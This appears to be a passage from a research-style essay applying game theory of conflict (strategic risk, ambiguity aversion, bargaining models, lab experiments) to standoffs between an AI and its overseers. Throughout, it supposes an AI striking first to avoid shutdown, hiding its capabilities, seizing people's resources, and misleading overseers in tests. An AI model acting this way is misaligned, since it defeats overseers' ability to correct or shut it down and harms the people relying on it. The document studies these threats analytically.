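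| | F | W | S | P needed without strategic risk | P needed with strategic risk | P needed at w = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new weapons | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5.35 |
| After new weapons | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.20 |

If an AI and its overseers both acquired cyber weapons that crippled whoever was caught off guard, the effect would depend on whether the theory of strategic risk or of ambiguity described them better. Such weapons would destabilise the peace under strategic risk but help to keep it between two people with average attitudes to ambiguity.

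Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons deter attacks even under strategic risk, because when weapons are destructive enough, it matters little who strikes first. They think this could explain why nuclear weapons helped keep the Cold War from turning into direct fighting, while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa.

Unequal strength makes peace harder without strategic risk, because the stronger group gains more from attacking, but it can make peace easier when there is strategic risk. The stronger group then loses little if it is attacked by surprise, and the weaker one does badly in a war even if it is not surprised. Suppose two equal groups have P = 6, F = 5, W = 3 and S = 1. Multiplying the two groups' values of P − F gives 1, and multiplying their values of W − S gives 4, so they fight. Now keep P at 6 and make one group much stronger, with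 F = 5.5, W = 5 and S = 4.5, while the other has F = 1, W = 0.5 and S = 0.4. The products are now 2.5 and 0.05, so peace survives.

Pessimists would also find peace easier in this example. The limit on w is one-third for each of the equal groups, but one-half for the stronger group and about 0.98 for the weaker one. The weaker group must still be able to do enough damage to keep F below P for the stronger one. Overseers who need an AI's work have another reason not to attack it, even if it is too weak to hurt them. If these results carry over to AI, the most dangerous period may be when the AI and its overseers are about equally strong.

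Chassang and Padró i Miquel also consider outsiders who stop a war after a delay. Without strategic risk, the prospect of intervention encourages attacks by making war less painful for the attacker. With strategic risk, intervention can help keep the peace by protecting the victim, especially if the victim's position would otherwise get steadily worse.

### The Hobbesian trap

It may be wrong to assume small errors for an AI whose goals nobody understands well. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, object that as the errors vanish, each player becomes very sure of the other's payoffs, which they find implausible in many conflicts. They instead study players who may be very unsure of those payoffs.

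*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows how this uncertainty can produce a spiral between rational players even if nobody attacks by mistake or receives a false alarm. Suppose peace is worth 0, a player who strikes a restrained opponent gains 1, and a player who is struck while restrained loses 10. Striking also brings a loss known only to the player who strikes, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

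A player with a cost below 1 strikes whatever it expects its opponent to do, and one player in nine is like this. If the opponent strikes with probability q, any player with a cost below 1 + 9q does better by striking. A one-in-nine chance of attack therefore leads players with costs up to 2 to strike as well. That raises the chance of attack to two in nine, so players with costs up to 3 also strike. This repeats until everyone strikes, although eight players in nine would have preferred peace if their opponent were peaceful.

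If costs instead range up to 18, many players would hold back even if they expected an attack, so the spiral stops early. One player in eighteen would strike in any case, and fear raises that share to one in nine. How much fear adds to the initial danger therefore depends on how likely the other side is to hold back whatever it expects.

Talking can sometimes stop the spiral of fear. In one equilibrium, players exchange messages that they can send without penalty. The most peaceful and the most aggressive players send friendly messages, while moderately tough players send hostile ones because doing so lets them find out exactly what the opponent will do. The spiral stops because these messages separate the moderately tough players from the rest. If the gain from a surprise attack is small enough, peace becomes almost certain. A third party that wants a conflict can make one more likely with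 a provocative announcement, even if everyone knows its motives.

Uncertainty can also promote peace when moves are strategic substitutes, as in chicken, because a greedy player may hold back for fear that the other side will fight. *The strategy and technology of conflict* finds that moves are strategic complements if conflict does the players little harm and striking first is a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise.

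Baliga and Sjöström give a related example with secret weapons. A large country may be greedy and attack a small country that is probably unarmed, or it may be fearful and attack one that is probably armed. Suppose the greedy type attacks if the probability of weapons is below 30% and the fearful type attacks if it is above 60%. A small country with a 40% chance of having weapons is safe as long as it hides the truth. If inspectors reveal the truth, one of the two types will attack.

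Hiding its capabilities might protect an AI both from overseers who would exploit a weak AI and from overseers who would shut down a dangerous one. Baliga and Sjöström call deliberate secrecy "ambiguity", but the players in their model assign ordinary probabilities, so uncertainty can prevent conflict even without ambiguity aversion.

### How the conditions for peace differ

Under ambiguity, each side's w must be below its own limit, (P − F)/((P − F) + (W − S)). The product condition for strategic risk holds exactly when the two sides' limits add up to more than one, so one side's large stake in peace can offset the other's small one.

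The AI in the earlier example, which might face a shutdown even if it complies, had a limit of 0.25. If its overseers depend heavily on its work and have P = 10, F = 4, W = 1 and S = 0, their limit is about 0.86. The table compares this pair with two sides that each have P = 6, F = 4, W = 3 and S = 0.

| | AI's limit | Overseers' limit | Under strategic risk | Under ambiguity, with w = 0.3 for both |
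|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers depend on the AI | 0.25 | 0.86 | peace can last | both strike |
| Equal, moderate stakes | 0.40 | 0.40 | both strike | peace can last |

In the first row, the overseers have so much to lose under strategic risk that they would strike only on a worse estimate than the AI would. An AI at its own cutoff can therefore be fairly sure that they will hold back. A pessimistic AI may also understand that its overseers don't want to strike, but it still gives a strike a weight of 0.3, more than it can tolerate.

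The two theories suggest different remedies. Under strategic risk, overseers can reassure an AI by having more to lose from a conflict. Under ambiguity, they have to improve the AI's payoffs or give it more confidence in its prediction. The first remedy works only if the AI can see what the overseers stand to lose and expects them to act on it, which seems more plausible after years of dealings than in a first confrontation.

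### The objection that ambiguity adds nothing

In a standoff with two moves, a pessimist makes the same choice as someone acting on an ordinary probability. Suppose an AI predicts a shutdown with probability q but does not fully trust the prediction. If a shutdown is bad for the AI whichever move it makes, the neo-additive rule gives the shutdown a total weight of w + (1 − δ)q. An AI that took this weight as the probability of a shutdown would make the same choice for any P, F, W and S. If q is zero, the weight is w, and the condition for peace is the one that Schelling and Ellsberg obtained without ambiguity.

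An early version of this objection came from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951, in a passage Ellsberg quotes, that Knight's uncertainties led to about the same reactions as ordinary risks. In summarizing his own paper, Ellsberg says that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. A critic could reply that these people think the worst outcomes are more likely than they admit.

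The objection is right for a single standoff with two moves. If an AI strikes first, nobody can tell from that choice alone whether it distrusted its prediction or expected a shutdown. But Ellsberg also writes in his summary that people who avoid ambiguity do not actually expect the worst, and this can matter beyond a single choice.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' probabilities have to be correct. If an AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to a strike by its overseers, the model must include a reason for them to strike that often. They might be irrational, as in Schelling's model, or have payoffs that the AI cannot see, as in the Hobbesian trap. Under ambiguity, the AI can give a strike a weight of 0.3 even though its overseers never strike and it correctly predicts that they will not. Across many similar standoffs, the feared strikes would sometimes happen in the Nash equilibrium but never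 under this kind of ambiguity.

A peaceful record also affects the two kinds of fear differently. Suppose overseers think there is a 30% chance that their AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would strike in half of its deployments, so they initially estimate a 15% chance of a strike. After three peaceful deployments, the chance that the AI is hostile is about 5%, and the chance of a strike in the next deployment is about 2.5%.

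Other overseers fully expect peace but have a w of 0.15. Under generalised Bayesian updating, the peaceful deployments do not surprise them, so their w stays at 0.15. If their payoffs change and their limit falls to 0.1, they strike, while the first overseers do not. This difference comes from the updating rule as much as from ambiguity itself, and it is probably too large, because confidence in a prediction may well grow with experience, as Eichberger and colleagues suspect.

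### Bets and hedges

Bets can distinguish the two kinds of fear more directly. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if the overseers strike and another pays 100 if they hold back. An AI that assigns a probability of 0.3 to a strike values the tickets at 30 and 70. A wholly pessimistic AI that predicts restraint with δ = 0.3 values them at 0 and 70. Both AIs act alike in the standoff, but the second AI's valuations add up to only 70, even though the two tickets together are certain to pay 100.

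The test fails if the AI resolves exactly half of its ambiguity pessimistically, because the optimistic weight then cancels the pessimistic one and the two prices add up to 100. This matters because Kilka and Weber's average for people is about one half. A test with three possible responses would still work. With δ = 0.52 and α = 0.5, the prices of tickets on shutdown, retraining and no action would add up to 126.

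Such a test would be hard to run on an AI that cared about the result. An AI that expects a shutdown might have no use for the winnings, and one that knows the purpose of the test could choose its prices to mislead its overseers.

A pessimist may also hedge when someone with ordinary probabilities would not. Suppose the overseers can spend a budget on emergency response, which is worth 10 if the AI strikes, or on putting the AI to use, which is worth 10 if it holds back. Each is worth nothing otherwise. They can also split the budget equally and get 5 either way. With ordinary probabilities, the split is worth the average of the two pure plans, so it can never be better than both. But if the overseers assign a capacity of 0.3 to a strike and 0.4 to restraint, the pure plans are worth 3 and 4, and the split is worth 5.

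If spending has diminishing returns, people with ordinary probabilities would split a budget too, so an observer would need to know the payoffs before taking a split as a sign of ambiguity aversion. Still, hedging is the difference most likely to affect a real standoff, because overseers usually have intermediate options, such as running an AI with restricted access.

### Bargaining, power shifts and focal points

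In the models so far, the two sides cannot divide what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the bargaining model of war, in which they can. Because war destroys resources, some agreement should leave both sides better off than fighting would.

Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. Goldstein argues that three causes of war could prevent such a deal and are especially likely between humans and AIs.

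In an information failure, the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it wants at least 64% of the resources. If humanity thinks it has a 50% chance, it wants at least 40%, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because benchmark scores are a poor measure of military strength, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. People may also be so sure of winning that they see no need to bargain.

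Ambiguity does not have to make this problem worse. Suppose each side thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 30% to 70%. If both judge war by the worst case, each expects only 24% of the resources from fighting, and the range of possible deals widens. If both judge it by the best case, each wants at least 56%, so no deal is possible. Pessimism about winning therefore favours peace, as it did in Lo's example with an unknown technical fact.

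Power shifts create a different problem, because the side that expects to become weaker may attack while it can still win. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. AIs could gain power as developers use more computing power and data, through sudden jumps in ability, or by improving themselves. Some compromises would also shift power, such as a deal that let an AI improve itself within limits or gave people an off switch.

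Pessimism about an AI's future strength would make a preventive war more likely. Suppose a war today would give the overseers a 50% chance of holding 80% of the resources in both this period and the next, which is worth 0.8 in total. If they wait, they get half of the resources now and expect a 40% chance of winning a war in the next period, which would secure them a share of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Waiting is worth 0.82 in total, so they wait.

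If the overseers give a weight of 0.3 to a worst case in which their chance falls to 10%, they act as though it were 31%. Waiting is then worth about 0.75, so they attack. This assumes they trust their estimate of today's odds more than their estimate of future odds, which seems reasonable when they can test the current AI but not its successors. The AI could offer them more now to prevent the attack, but it would need to know how pessimistic they are.

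Goldstein's remaining cause, the lack of focal points, concerns how far a war escalates. Human enemies can sometimes limit a war by stopping at a river or sparing civilians, because each expects the other to recognise the same line. An AI may have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game with P = 0.4, F = 0.3, W = 0.1 and S = 0, which gives a limit of 0.5 on w. Two sides with average human attitudes to ambiguity could keep such a war limited if each expected the other to do so. Without a familiar line to stop at, each would have less reason to expect restraint from the other and less confidence in any prediction. With δ close to one, each side would escalate if it resolved more than half of its ambiguity pessimistically. Ambiguity probably worsens this cause more directly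 than Goldstein's other two.

His remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and separate civilian and military AIs. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list of the penalties for each hostile act. The list would give both sides a line to recognise and could also lower δ.

### Restraint for economic reasons

A very powerful AI might hold back without fearing anyone. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people could punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI would trade with them. Thompson is more interested in an AI that people cannot punish.

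If such an AI has rivals, people can move to one that takes less. If it has none, it still loses future income by taking everything now, because people then have less reason to produce more. Suppose seizing everything gives it 100 now and 20 in each later period, while a tax gives it 60 in every period. If it values the next period at γ times the current one, the tax is better when γ is above 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

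Even an AI that can seize people's goods only once may pay them in advance, since it cannot steal what they have not yet produced. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and it cares little about the future.

This depends on people producing something that the AI could not produce more efficiently by using their land and energy itself. Mohseni's objection to comparative advantage applies here too, since a more capable AI may lose little by doing without people. An AI that taxes people indefinitely is also far from being under their control.

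If the AI holds back for this reason, its restraint is not evidence that uncertainty about human resistance deterred it. Ambiguity could still weaken that restraint. An AI that gives extra weight w to the possibility of losing its human taxpayers to a rival before the next period acts as though γ were γ(1 − w). With γ = 0.6, it would seize everything once w exceeded one-sixth.

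## Whether people and AI models play this way

Most evidence about strategic ambiguity comes from university students who play unfamiliar games once, for a few pounds or euros. Researchers cannot set a player's δ directly, but they can change who the opponent is, or change the payoffs so that the same pessimism should matter more.

### A grandmother and a game theorist

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, ran an experiment with 54 people, nearly all of them students, at a laboratory in Bonn. Some played against both an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony, who had trouble understanding the experiment, and a professor of game theory. Both opponents were real people who had recorded their choices beforehand. In every game, one of the participant's three moves gave the same payoff whatever the opponent did.

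Eighteen participants faced both opponents. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty about the theorist's behaviour at 3.3 on average and about the grandmother's at 1.6. If they were averse to ambiguity, they would have taken the guaranteed payoff more often against the grandmother, and they did so in all three kinds of game.

| Kind of game | Guaranteed payoff, against the grandmother | Guaranteed payoff, against the theorist |
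|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements, one Nash equilibrium | 36% | 21% |
| Strategic complements, several Nash equilibria | 55% | 33% |
| Strategic substitutes | 28% | 18% |

This support is weak because, if the opponent made no difference, gaps this large would turn up by chance about 8% to 11% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. In the first kind of game, 44% of the choices against the theorist were a move that fits neither Nash equilibrium nor equilibrium under ambiguity.

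Another group of 18 faced only the grandmother, and a third group of 18 played each other. These two groups behaved almost identically, although only nine people in the third group had comparable roles. People who faced only the grandmother rated their certainty about her at 2.6, compared with 1.6 among people who faced both her and the theorist. Yet in the games with complements, the first of these groups took the guaranteed payoff more often than the second. People's ratings of their own certainty may therefore be a poor guide to δ.

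Changing the payoffs had a clearer effect. Eichberger and colleagues raised the guaranteed payoff in steps from 25 to 97, while the best payoff stayed at 100. In the games with several equilibria, which resemble assurance games, raising the guaranteed payoff this far lowers the limit on w from about 0.73 to 0.03. More participants took the guaranteed payoff as it rose, and the increase was statistically significant in all three kinds of game against the grandmother but in none against the theorist. But ordinary doubt would produce the same pattern, because anyone who sees a 4% chance of ending up with nothing should prefer a certain 97 to a gamble on 100.

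These games also differ from most standoffs in that the pessimistic choice always has a guaranteed payoff. They resemble the decision of an AI that can avoid shutdown by complying, and are much less informative about an AI that might be shut down even if it complies.

### Paying for safety

In *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, Kelsey and le Roux (2014) had 80 participants in Delhi and Exeter play a game in which two players tried to coordinate without talking. One of the players could instead choose a safe option that paid a guaranteed amount, which varied from 60 to 260. Otherwise, that player got 300 from one way of coordinating, 100 from the other and nothing if coordination failed.

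When x is above 100, standard reasoning gives a single answer. The player would rather take x than aim for 100, so the partner should expect an attempt at the 300 and go along with it. The player should therefore aim for the 300 and get it. But 73% of players took the safe option when x was 120, and the share rose to 98% at higher values.

Pessimism can explain this only if it is strong. A player who expects the partner to cooperate values the attempt at 300(1 − w), so the safe option is better when w is above 1 − x/300.

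| Safe payoff x | Lowest w at which the safe option is better |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.60 |
| 170 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.33 |
| 230 | 0.23 |
| 260 | 0.13 |

Kilka and Weber's average of 0.26 is enough only in the last two rows. Kelsey and le Roux explain the choices at x = 120 by assuming that players are wholly pessimistic, with δ = 0.6. This assumption leaves out the optimism that Kilka and Weber also found.

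These choices can be explained more simply, without ambiguity. The partners split about evenly between their two moves, so aiming for the 300 was worth about 150 on average, and the safe option was the better choice at every value of x from 170 up. Kelsey and le Roux acknowledge that players who think only one or two steps ahead might also choose it. At x = 120, an ordinary dislike of risk would be enough to explain the choice. The hardest result to explain is that 30% took the safe option at x = 60, when a suitable random mix of the other moves would have averaged 75. This was the last game, so some of them may have got used to choosing it.

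Between games, the participants bet on an urn like Ellsberg's. Red had known odds, and 57 of the 80 participants chose it over blue when every colour paid 100. Half of those 57 stopped choosing red when it paid 95 instead. The correlation between choosing red and choosing the safe option in the game was close to zero, so a person's urn bets were almost no help in predicting their play in a standoff.

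### Optimism in the Goeree–Holt experiments

The players who took the safe payoff of 30 in the Goeree–Holt game described earlier may have wanted to avoid losing money, since each of their other moves could end in a loss. Goeree and Holt also ran a version with 300 added to every payoff, so that nobody could lose. The share taking the safe option fell only from 68% to 64%. Eichberger and Kelsey count this in favour of ambiguity as the explanation.

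The other player's behaviour suggests optimism. Anyone who expected the opponent to play safe should have chosen the move worth 30 in that case, but 68% chose a move worth only 10. That move could earn as much as 200, while the alternative could earn at most 50. In Eichberger and Kelsey's account, the move chosen by the 68% is better if the optimistic weight h is more than about 13% of 1 − δ, the weight on the prediction. With Kilka and Weber's averages, h is 54% of 1 − δ, so the same typical attitudes can explain one player's caution and the other's boldness.

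Eichberger and Kelsey also use optimism to explain how people play the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed more pays a penalty to the other. A player does best by claiming one cent less than the opponent, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 180. With a penalty of 180 cents, almost 80% of players claimed 185 or less. With a penalty of 5 cents, almost 80% claimed 295 or more. Eichberger and Kelsey argue that a little optimism makes a high claim worthwhile when the penalty is small, but a little pessimism rules it out when the penalty is large.

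They fitted this account to results that were already known, however, and a theory that allows both optimism and pessimism can fit many results. Even after choosing parameters to suit, they say only that the theory is "not obviously incompatible" with the high claims. A rival theory, quantal response equilibrium, assumes that people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them little. It fits as well, because claiming too much costs little when the penalty is 5 cents.

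An experiment by Di Mauro and Castro, which Kelsey and le Roux recount, is better evidence for the theory in games where each player wants to do the opposite of the other. People contributed to a shared fund with a partner. They gave more when the partner's behaviour was ambiguous than when they knew the odds, as the theory predicts for pessimists. Generosity towards the partner cannot explain the difference, because they knew it was a computer simulation.

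### How attitudes vary between people and games

Many players do not seem to be pessimists. In *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, Ivanov (2011) classified 32% of his participants as ambiguity-loving, 46% as neutral and 22% as ambiguity-averse. The classification depended on what participants expected their opponents to do, and he relied on their stated expectations without paying them for accuracy.

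Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, avoided this by first measuring attitudes with bets presented as games. His participants in Vancouver then played a game in which one move guaranteed 18 Canadian dollars and the other two paid either 25 or 14, depending on the opponent's move. Players who dislike neither risk nor ambiguity should never take the 18, and if they also know their opponents reason the same way, only one of the other two moves makes sense. Calford analysed the 116 of 206 participants who made no mistakes on comprehension questions and whose attitude to risk was clear. The table gives the share who chose that move.

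| | Not ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | 74% | 58% |
| High risk aversion | 61% | 41% |

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion both seem to matter, but only the 41% is statistically different from the 74%. Ambiguity aversion was more common among people with high risk aversion (55%) than low (25%). If an experiment measures only one of the two, some of the effect it finds will therefore be due to the other. The grandmother experiment and Kelsey and le Roux's both have this problem, since neither measured attitudes to known risks.

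Calford also showed other participants how their opponents had chosen in the bets. These participants adjusted their play, though more in response to an opponent's aversion to risk than to aversion to ambiguity. The claim that a single pessimist can bring about mutual strikes in an assurance game requires the other side to work out that the pessimist will strike. People seem to reason about an opponent's attitudes, but perhaps not reliably enough to make mutual strikes inevitable.

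Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, come closest to separating pessimism from a gloomy estimate of what others will do. They asked 228 people in Berlin what they expected others to do in a game and how much money they would accept instead of playing it. They compared this amount with what the same person would accept instead of a lottery with the same payoffs and known odds that matched the person's estimate. Because the estimate was the same in both cases, it could not explain why someone would accept less for the game than for the lottery.

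In an assurance game, the median participant gave the hoped-for outcome 6.5 percentage points less weight than their own estimate implied. In a market-entry game, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, the median was 21 points more weight. These figures exclude 102 people who gave inconsistent answers. With nearly everyone included, the differences are 13 points less in the assurance game and 10 points more in the market-entry game. Bruttel and colleagues found no general dislike of depending on another player.

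A shift of 6.5 points would rarely start a fight. In the assurance game used earlier (P = 6, F = 5, W = 1, S = 0), it would change someone's choice only if they put the chance of a strike between about 43% and 50%. Some people were much more pessimistic than the median, but others were optimistic.

In the market-entry game, unlike in chicken, a player who held back did better against an aggressive opponent, getting 20 if the other player was aggressive and 15 if not. Of the 126 consistent participants, 101 held back, so most of the optimists were hoping for an aggressive opponent. The result therefore may not show that optimism makes people reckless in chicken.

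*Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) compared bets on whether another player would be trustworthy with bets on nature and on human choices that involved no strategy. People were less sensitive to differences in likelihood when they bet on trustworthiness, treating good and bad odds as more alike than they were, but they did not dislike these bets more. In the neo-additive rule, this looks like a higher δ rather than a higher α. If overseers react in the same way, they will worry too much about an AI they think is very probably safe and too little about one they think is very probably dangerous.

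### Language models and urns

Researchers have started to test language models on Ellsberg's kind of choice. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a model chooses whether to bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most of the models tested, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more consistently than people do.

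This does not show that the models have a large w. The two bets offer the same prize, so a model with no aversion to ambiguity would be indifferent between them, and even a slight habit of picking the known urn would push its score close to 100%. Such a habit could come from the many discussions of Ellsberg's paradox in training data. Calford avoided this problem by paying $30.10 for a win on the unknown urn and $30 for a win on the known one, so that someone neutral toward ambiguity would prefer the unknown urn. Lowering the prize on the known urn step by step would show how much a model would give up to avoid ambiguity. Among Kelsey and le Roux's participants, a 5% cut changed half of the choices.

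The models' preference can also change. *Sparks of Rationality* steered models towards sadness in two ways, one of which moved Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B towards neutrality. If an induced mood can shift the preference, a change of wording might too. Models of this size are also much less capable than the agents leading companies now deploy, which may have different attitudes.

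Even a precise measurement with urns might not carry over to a standoff, given how poorly urns predicted people's play against each other.

### From students to governments and AIs

Participants earned about 10.50 euros on average in Bonn, 21.80 euros in Berlin and 26.60 Canadian dollars in Vancouver. Multiplying P, F, W and S by a million would not change any of the theory's thresholds for w, which depend only on ratios. Larger stakes could still change δ and α. A government that might lose control of an AI would gather intelligence and argue for weeks. This could lower δ, or raise it by revealing how little anyone knows.

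Training also seems to matter. Kelsey and le Roux mention classroom exercises with urns in which many PhD students were neutral towards ambiguity, while many MBA students sought it out. Security officials and AI laboratory staff probably don't respond to ambiguity as the average undergraduate does. Overseers also face a machine, and Bruttel and colleagues cite an experiment by Farjam in which people preferred uncertainty from a computer to uncertainty from other people, although the computer was not an opponent with aims of its own.

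The numbers from these experiments should therefore not be used to set a threshold for any real standoff. The finding most likely to carry over is that attitudes depend on the situation, which is a reason to measure them in a setting as close to the standoff as possible.

For an AI facing shutdown, human averages are even weaker evidence, because developers can change a model's attitudes by training it. But an AI is easier to test in some ways. The researchers in Bonn had people memorise digits between games to make them forget the previous game, whereas a model can start every game with no memory of the last. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times. The main difficulties are that a capable model may recognise a test, and that it may not care about a shutdown that exists only in the experiment.

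### An experiment to separate pessimism from expectation

A feasible experiment would start with people in both roles. The overseers choose whether to leave the AI alone, restrict it or shut it down. The player in the AI's role gets the following payoffs, in pounds.

| AI's move | Left alone | Restricted | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose one player puts the chance of a shutdown at 30% and the chance of being left alone at 70%, and trusts this estimate. A second player fully expects the overseers to leave the AI alone but has δ = 0.4 and α = 0.75, so w is 0.3 and h is 0.1. Both value restraint at 4.2 and a strike at 4.4, so both strike.

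Experimenters can tell them apart with side bets, using the matching probabilities of Li and colleagues. If a ticket pays a prize when some event happens, its matching probability is the chance of winning that would make a lottery with known odds for the same prize equally attractive to the player. The experimenters would measure this for a ticket on each of the three responses and on each pair of responses.

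| Ticket pays if the overseers | Player who expects a 30% chance of shutdown | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| leave the AI alone | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| restrict it | 0 | 0.1 |
| shut it down | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| leave it alone or restrict it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| leave it alone or shut it down | 1 | 0.7 |
| restrict it or shut it down | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Under the neo-additive rule, each matching probability is h + (1 − δ)π, where π is the player's estimate for that event. The matching probabilities for the three single events add up to 3h + (1 − δ), and those for the three pairs of events add up to 3h + 2(1 − δ). Subtracting the first total from the second gives 1 − δ. Either total then gives h, and the formula gives the estimate for each event. The pessimist's totals are 0.9 and 1.5, so δ is 0.4, h is 0.1 and the estimated chance of a shutdown is zero. The other player's totals are 1 and 2, so δ is zero.

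The players would then face the same payoffs against a computer that picks its response at random with known odds. Kelsey and le Roux propose a similar control, with odds equal to how often people chose each move. Setting the odds to each player's own estimates instead would remove the ambiguity without changing expectations. The pessimist should now hold back, since the computer is certain to leave the AI alone, and the other player should still strike. To keep people from distorting their answers, the experimenters should not announce this stage until the side bets are over, and they should pay for one decision drawn at random. Bruttel and colleagues calculated that they needed 208 participants to detect a small effect, which is a reasonable target here too.

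Language models could then take the AI's role against human overseers whose decisions determine whether the model's task continues. The experimenters would repeat the side bets with the responses in a different order, with neutral labels in place of "shut down", and with the standoff described as a business dispute. If δ and α changed a lot between versions, the model would have no stable attitude to ambiguity for overseers to rely on. If they stayed about the same and the model stopped striking once it knew the odds, clearer rules about shutdown might be enough to prevent a first strike. A model that kept striking would need evidence that a shutdown was less likely than it thought, or better payoffs from not striking.
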